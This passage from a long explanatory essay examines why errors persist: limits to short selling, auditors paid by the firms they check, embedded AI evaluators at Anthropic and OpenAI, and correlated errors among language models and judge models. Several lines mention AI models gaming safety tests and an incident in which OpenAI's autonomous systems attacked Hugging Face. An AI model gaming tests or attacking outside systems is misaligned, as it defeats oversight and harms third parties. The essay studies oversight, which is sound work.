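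An American regulator made it possible to test this with an experiment that eased restrictions on short selling for some shares, chosen almost at random. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, compared 11 anomalies among these shares and the rest. Trading on the anomalies returned 0.72 percentage points a month less among the chosen shares, or about 9 points a year. All of the difference came from the shares an investor would sell short. The size of the effect is a bit surprising for a modest rule change, but its direction is what the theory predicts.

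Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, reached a similar result in a different way. Some share prices move a lot for company-specific reasons, which makes a bet on those shares hard to hedge, so limits to arbitrage should let bigger pricing errors survive in them. They found this for overpriced shares but not for underpriced ones. There must therefore be some other explanation for shares that stay too cheap, perhaps that they are riskier than they look. The theory does fit overpriced shares such as Palm's, which sceptics could hardly find to borrow.

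Short sellers sometimes win. Brunnermeier and Nagel found one kind of hedge fund, the short-selling specialists, that bet against technology shares at the right time. These funds began to target technology only after July 1999 and had large bets in place by the peak, but they held only 0.3% of hedge fund assets. Even a short seller who was right in the end could face large losses first. Someone who sold technology shares short at the end of September 1999 would have seen them almost double by February. By the end of 2000 the shares had probably fallen back to near the price at which she sold, so she might have made very little even then.

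Short sellers of the German payments company Wirecard won a clearer victory. In early 2016, when its shares cost about €40, anonymous short sellers published a report accusing the company of fraud. By September 2018 the shares cost more than €190. In 2019 the German financial regulator banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months and filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and journalists at the *Financial Times*. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. A trader who had shorted one share at €40 and held on would have made almost €40, after being down €150 at one point.

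Wirecard's short sellers had published their evidence, as the ones in Ljungqvist and Qian's study did, but publication alone took more than four years to work. They had to persuade people that money in distant bank accounts was missing, which readers couldn't check. The settlement event came when auditors asked the banks, which said they had no such accounts. An AI finding that depends on confidential logs or a company's internal tests would probably have the same problem.

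### Bets against AI shares

The investor Michael Burry has been sceptical of two booms. In one, he bet against American mortgage bonds from 2005. When his investors lost patience and asked for their money, he refused to release much of it, and they made large profits when the bonds collapsed. Unlike Robertson's investors, many of Burry's couldn't leave, which supports Shleifer and Vishny's point about locked-in money.

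In November 2025 Burry disclosed options that would gain value if shares fell in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The same month he ended his firm's registration as an investment adviser and began returning outside investors' money, telling them that his view of what shares were worth had differed from the market's for some time. Unlike Robertson, whose investors forced him out, Burry chose to leave, but he still stopped managing other people's money about a year before AI shares fell sharply.

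The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). After another fall on 4 December it stood at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), still slightly above its level of about 23,800 when Burry disclosed his options. Someone who bet against the whole index on the day of his disclosure would have been losing money even after the sell-off, although bets on particular companies may have done much better or worse.

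The fall doesn't show that AI shares were in a bubble. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) lists investors' worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, but also the chance that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. A share price can be reasonable before news like an election result and still fall after it. To show that AI shares were overpriced in October, a sceptic would need an argument based on what was known in October, like the calculation about internet companies' earnings in 2000. Such an argument is harder to win about AI companies than it was about companies with hardly any sales, because AI companies' revenues and the abilities of their systems have often grown faster than forecasters expected.

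### The cases that history keeps

These cases give stronger evidence for some of the five ways correction can fail than for others. The evidence is strongest for correction that doesn't pay, because the experiment with short-selling rules covers many shares and comes close to a controlled test. There is also fairly strong evidence, at least for housing, that the supposed experts may share the error. Tiger's backers left just before they would have been repaid, but we can't tell how often this happens from one fund that had several other problems. Hoare's Bank and the hedge funds fit the idea that informed people wait, but they waited because it was profitable, so they are weak evidence about an insurer who gains nothing from a bad sealant and is merely nervous about speaking first. Wirecard's critics faced official penalties for disagreeing, which is suggestive, but this is also a single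 case.

Hindsight affects all of these examples. Suppose sceptics declare 20 booms to be bubbles and five of them collapse. A history of famous collapses would include only those five, so the sceptics would seem to have been right every time, when they were right only a quarter of the time. The sceptics who were wrong about the other 15 would also have lost clients and looked foolish, and deservedly, because they were mistaken. Robertson and Burry are famous partly because prices later fell as they had expected. Even Brunnermeier and Nagel defend their choice of technology shares partly by showing that these were the shares that soared and then crashed.

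The same selection leaves almost no evidence about errors that never reach a settlement event. People call something a bubble once it bursts. If a price stayed too high for 50 years, most people would accept it as correct, and economists would have trouble proving otherwise. A false answer about a slow and hidden harm could last in the same way, and nobody would count the people who disputed it as a correct minority.

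## Auditors and experts who are penalised for disagreeing

A regulator filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard's critics, but most penalties for disagreeing are less dramatic. For example, a client who dislikes an auditor's report hires a different auditor the next year.

Suppose an audit firm checks 15 factories for pollution, makes $300 a year from each, and finds that one is over the legal limit. If it reports this, the factory will switch to another auditor and the firm will lose that $300. If it writes down a passing figure and the regulator finds out, it will lose its licence and all $4,500 a year. The firm therefore gains by lying as long as its chance of getting caught is below one in 15.

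If nine of the ten local auditors are honest, the factory can hire the tenth and may not have to sack anyone. The other nine lose the business without delivering an unwelcome report, so nobody can tell that they would have disagreed.

### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit and measure pollution in three seasons of the year.

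Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. Factories that reported paying anything paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500), and most of them paid less than a proper audit would have cost. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

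An auditor who never measures a factory's pollution doesn't know that the factory is breaking the law. Penalties for disagreeing can therefore stop overseers from finding an error, as well as from reporting it.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions. The researchers randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system, which made four changes:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
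2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end the same engineers re-checked a sample of them. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because a suspiciously clean result would attract more attention. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

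Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and comparing each auditor's work across the two gave the same result. The new system therefore didn't work just by bringing in more honest people.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

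Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. In the example of the firm with 15 clients, a 20% chance of losing its licence would cost it $900 on average, more than the $300 it gains by lying. But random assignment might have been enough without re-checks, since a factory can't punish an auditor it isn't allowed to replace. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

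Before the experiment, the regulator mostly filed audits without acting on them, because it didn't believe them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator was ignoring them. False reports can make honest ones less useful and give auditors less reason to write them. An auditor who reported a violation under the old system might have lost the client without changing anything.

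Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis are a less controlled example. Companies that sold bonds usually paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared how two teams inside a single agency judged bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency seems to have sold ratings that were less accurate than the judgement of some of its own staff. Another study, by Strobl and Xia, compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

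Payment can't fully explain why raters repeat their clients' mistakes, because a rater who sincerely shares a mistake will repeat it without being paid to. Many mortgage specialists, for example, believed in the housing boom enough to buy second homes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, mostly with the permission of the companies that make them. Until recently, these testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to let some evaluators work within their organisations.

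Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October that it had let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff take part and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Donors fund METR. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

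A month earlier, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. That arrangement is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or a government, but that neither source exists yet. Gujarat's experiment used a shared pool.

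OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed subject, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Their terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out those for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The lab will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

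| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Main pressures on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory can switch auditors |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Surprise re-checks, then pay for accuracy |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses whom to admit | METR's donors | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the report |
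| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has a large business relationship with Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Not OpenAI, except for computing and facilities | OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from the company they assess, but that company still controls their access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it next time. This puts Transluce in a position a bit like that of an auditor hoping to keep a client. The public announcement helps, because people would notice if OpenAI dropped Transluce after a critical report.

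METR doesn't seem to have lost access by disagreeing so far. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, then an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but added that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

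METR's terms also improved during the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions. The newer terms are better because a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it. But METR is only one evaluator, and nobody can count the evaluators that companies chose not to invite.

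### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Some arrangements let an evaluator disagree in public but not show why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since faster development elsewhere could add to the risk under study.

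Anyone with an oven can repeat the sealant tests, but because of the redactions, readers of METR's report still have to trust METR. If Anthropic disputed the conclusion, most readers could judge between the two only by reputation. METR was allowed to describe the redactions and state how far its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what sort of evidence is missing.

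Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a similar right at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work there for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether OpenAI is protecting confidential information or suppressing an embarrassing finding, since such findings will often rest on confidential evidence.

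The rules on talking to staff may matter more. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks the company has overlooked a danger can't approach Apollo quietly under these terms, even though she may be in the correct minority that an outside assessor ought to hear from.

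Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could still correct errors, perhaps faster than a public report would, if OpenAI wants to correct them.

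### What a legal duty to be audited would add

All these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of frontier AI to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't end a compulsory audit because it dislikes the results.

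But audits were compulsory in Gujarat too, and the law there produced a market in cheap false reports. If an AI developer can choose and pay its auditor, it may have the same reason as the factories to pick a lenient one. A law that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund would copy the part of the experiment that was hardest for factories to get around.

Surprise re-checks would be harder to copy in AI safety. Two engineers who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has nothing equivalent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on a safety test may just have learned to game it. If two auditors disagreed, a regulator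 might not be able to tell which of them had been careless. Paying auditors for agreeing with a re-check could then teach them to predict the second auditor's opinion, which is close to the herding problem that Scharfstein and Stein described.

### The case for depending on the company

Independent auditors can miss problems that insiders can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this from an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before any model was ready for release, so Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had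 an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for problems that occur only inside the company.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was only slightly below two, and Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of about 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that criticism.

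An evaluator who depends on a company may therefore catch more errors than an independent one, even if it softens some of its findings. Suppose an outsider can detect 20 of 100 problems and reports all 20. An insider who detects 60 and withholds a third still reports 40. The comparison changes if the insider withholds the most serious problems, or if others stop checking because they assume the insider would have spoken up.

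The experiment in Gujarat suggests that evaluators may be able to have both access and independence. The regulator's rules let auditors enter the factories and take readings, although the factories neither picked nor paid them. In AI, the main obstacle to a similar arrangement is probably a shortage of expertise. METR is already working with both companies, and choosing evaluators at random wouldn't mean much if only a handful of organisations could do the job.

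### Experts who overrule a popular system

A doctor who uses AI in her own work doesn't depend on its maker for access or fees, but she may still give up correct judgements for two different reasons.

The first is that the AI is usually right. Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as healthy or diseased. She would be right about 80 of them on her own, the AI is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, she is right and the AI wrong on 8 scans, and the reverse is true on 18. If she can't tell the two groups apart, she should defer to the AI every time, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%. This helps her patients, but her final reports repeat all ten of the AI's mistakes, including the eight scans she had judged correctly.

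She can do better if she tends to be more confident when she is right. Say she feels sure on five of the eight scans where she is right and two of the 18 where she is wrong. If she overrules the AI on those seven scans and defers to it on the rest, her accuracy rises to 93%.

Penalties are the second reason. Imagine that a wrong decision costs her $10,000 in legal and professional trouble if she followed the AI, but $30,000 if she overruled it. To keep her own costs down, she should overrule the AI only if

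chance that she is right > (cost of wrongly overruling) ÷ (cost of wrongly overruling + cost of wrongly following)

which is 75% here. On the seven scans where she feels sure, she is right five times out of seven, or 71%. She therefore defers on those as well, and her accuracy falls back to 90%. A patient who is harmed equally by either kind of mistake would want her to use a threshold of 50%.

Penalties don't always favour agreeing with the AI. If courts punished doctors more for following a wrong AI than for wrongly overruling it, a doctor might overrule it even when she was probably mistaken. The penalty may also depend on what the AI said. If it flags a tumour and she dismisses the warning, a lawyer can later use the record against her. If it sees nothing and she orders another test, the worst result is usually an unnecessary test. She might then feel free to correct the AI when it misses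 a tumour, but not when it raises a false alarm.

A building inspector who looks at the flue sealant is probably under pressure to approve it. If he rejects it and turns out to be wrong, the builder will complain about the cost of replacing it. If he approves it and there is a fire, he can point out that every popular assistant called it safe, and this excuse is stronger the more people made the same mistake.

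A hospital could keep some of this information by having the radiologist record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. She could still defer to the AI and benefit from its accuracy, but someone who compared the two sets of judgements would find the eight AI mistakes she had caught, mixed in with 18 of her own. The comparison would reveal fewer of the AI's mistakes if she and the AI tended to misread the same scans.

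## Whether different AI models make independent errors

A contractor who doubts an AI assistant's answer about a sealant can ask two other assistants. Companies run similar checks on a large scale, using judge models to grade other models' answers. These checks can reveal a mistake only if the models make different mistakes.

### Why several checkers can beat one

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the basic argument for asking several people. Kohli explains his jury theorem in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). If every voter does better than chance and they all vote independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and eventually approaches certainty. For example, if independent voters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the majority is right about 90% of the time on a panel of three and 98% of the time on a panel of nine.

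Both conditions matter. If nine checkers always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only as often as any one of them, 80% of the time. And if each checker is right only 40% of the time on some subject, perhaps because the common belief about it is false, adding checkers makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A majority vote of three is then right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

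Most real panels fall somewhere between full independence and identical mistakes. Error correlation, written *r*, measures where they fall in that range. If two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong and their errors are independent, we would expect both to miss the same 4 questions. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss about 10, and with a correlation of 1, both miss all 20.

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula for that number comes from averaging. When *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. For *n* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

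effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so correlation puts a limit on what any number of forecasters can add:

| Error correlation | Three models count as | Ten models count as | Unlimited models count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

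### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards that give every model the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would produce 33% agreement. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

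Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but another good model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so this agreement may not all be error.

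### When the judge marks by its own answers

When one model grades another, it can mark mistakes they share as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by counting an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge model's own answer. The judges scored weaker models too high, especially models from the judge's own company. They scored better models too low, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

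Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the judge gets 80 right:

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the judge is right | 55 | 77 |
| Right answers where the judge is wrong | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 9 | 4 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The better model loses 13 marks on questions where it could have corrected the judge. If the judge wrongly believes that the sealant is safe, an assistant that says the seal fails loses a mark, and every assistant that repeats the error gains one. A developer who chose between versions of an assistant by these marks could discard the version that was right.

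This test is a bit harsher than real use, where many judge models also read the reasons behind an answer and a good argument might change the verdict. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against questions with known answers to measure how much it inflates each model's score. But this requires someone to know the answers, and the answer key may also be wrong on a question where nearly everyone is mistaken.

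### Shared errors in forecasting

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of the event in each of 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does.

The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models. Because the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro also recalculated the average correlation without the 154 questions that all three got right with near certainty, and got 0.78.

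A high correlation of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a misconception. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two models' forecasts are each set to 30% or 70% by a separate coin toss. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Averaging many such forecasts would help very little, as the formula implies, but the reason is that they contain no information about the events, not that the models share a misconception.

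Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. The human forecasters on Metaculus also did much better, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so a good part of the models' error was avoidable. (The humans could follow the news, though, while the models saw only the question and some background.)

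Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Over that period, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that the errors haven't spread. If AI had shifted people's forecasts by as much as Spiro's best estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting the shift. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and track their own accuracy, so they are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot, and less likely to do so than a contractor installing a boiler, for example.

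Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's launch, people and models tended to overestimate probabilities on the same topics. On technology questions, both gave probabilities that were 25 points too high on average. Across five topics, the correlation between human and model bias was 0.87, which suggests that the models learned these mistakes from people's writing. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but with only five topics, either result could be due to chance. If the models did learn their mistakes from people, a human expert who learned from the same sources may not be a very independent check on them.

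### Tests on newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. More recent tests also show shared errors, although the extent depends heavily on the models and the task.

In the most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers on 400 questions where the right choice was known. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

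Using strong models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three Google models. The errors of smaller, weaker models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. Adding five of these weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8.

The larger panel wasn't always more accurate. The majority of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On a second set of questions, about safety, the strong models were right only about 70% of the time, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% against 68.0% for the strong models' majority. Weak but different checkers seem most useful on questions that the strong ones often get wrong.

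Kohli asked nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel matched the majority view of 100 human readers 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. The last four judges added only 0.22 to the effective number of independent judges.

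Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and the panel did better than any single judge. Changing the model family helped more than changing the prompt. A panel is most redundant when its members are copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies that traded forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than one copy alone.

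| Test | Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Three strong models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

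In forecasting, too, an unusual model can add more to a team than a more accurate one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other.

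In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a simple algorithm to combine forecasts from 15 models. The algorithm tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. But the combined forecast was only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, with an average squared error of 0.241 compared with 0.25.

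Models' errors may also be most alike on questions that are new to them. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024, which most of the models could have learned about in training, and 0.62 for events after the middle of 2025. The increase came mainly from the four models that were versions of Claude. As in Spiro's study, much of the correlation may arise because the models were scored against the same outcomes, especially if they all gave cautious forecasts when they didn't know the answer.

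### When every model is wrong

A single figure for correlation leaves out something that matters a great deal to a correct minority, which is whether there is one. Suppose three models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and every pair fails together on 10 of them. This could happen in two ways:

| | All pairs share the same 10 questions | Each pair shares a different 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the majority is wrong | 10 | 30 |
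| Questions where all three are wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Questions where one model is right and outvoted | 0 | 30 |

The correlation is the same in both columns. The majority does worse in the right-hand column, but at least one model there always has the right answer, so a better way of settling disagreements could recover it. No method of choosing among the models can help in the left-hand column.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of the models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while the expected share, based on the correlations between pairs of models, was just over 2%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and it would be lower if the official answer to any of them is mistaken. The models also may not have all given the same wrong answer.

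Correct judges can also be outvoted by a group that makes similar errors. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 questions that a majority of their ten small-model judges got wrong. On 104 of them, removing one such group gave the right result, because the remaining judges included enough correct ones to win the vote. Choosing which group to remove, though, requires a set of trusted answers to compare the judges with.

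### Hard questions or shared misconceptions

Two models might miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and each model has a 5% chance of missing an easy question and a 55% chance of missing a hard one. Suppose also that, among questions of the same difficulty, one model's errors are independent of the other's. Each model will miss about 30% of the test, and both will miss the same question about 15 times, compared with 9 if every question were equally hard. Over the whole test, their errors have a correlation of about 0.3.

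In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards from the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. They estimated the difficulty of every question as well as the ability of every model. On Helm, most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some excess agreement remained, mostly among models with a common origin.

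But Jo and colleagues also show that the adjustment can hide shared errors. Their method estimates how hard each question is from the models' wrong answers. If every model wrongly answers that the sealant is safe, the method will rate the question as very hard and treat the agreement as expected. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent of each other. The same models looked much more alike once the comparison included other companies' models, which got different questions wrong. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

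Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli used disagreement among human readers and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, or 14% with a finer measure. Hossain and colleagues used the mistakes of weaker models, and the correlation between the strong models barely changed. These results suggest that strong models share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, at least on these tasks. Neither measure is perfect, because a question can be easy for people and still hard for any AI.

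One likely reason different AI models make the same errors is that they share training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove that when a dataset contains no example of some rare case, any number of models trained on it may all fail on that case. If one page in a thousand is about the case, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of containing no such page. Training ten models on that sample doesn't reduce this chance, but increasing the sample to 3,000 pages reduces it to 5%. The five testers' measurements could easily be missing from every assistant's training data.

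Models can also make errors on the same questions because they read the same misleading material when they answer. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three older models used evidence from the web to decide whether events had happened. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, typically because the evidence was unclear, incomplete or misleading.

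For a contractor who wants a second opinion today, three assistants that make the same mistake are no better than one, whatever the cause of the mistake. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training data might correct a shared misconception, though it probably wouldn't help with a question that is too hard for current AI.

### When wrong answers scatter

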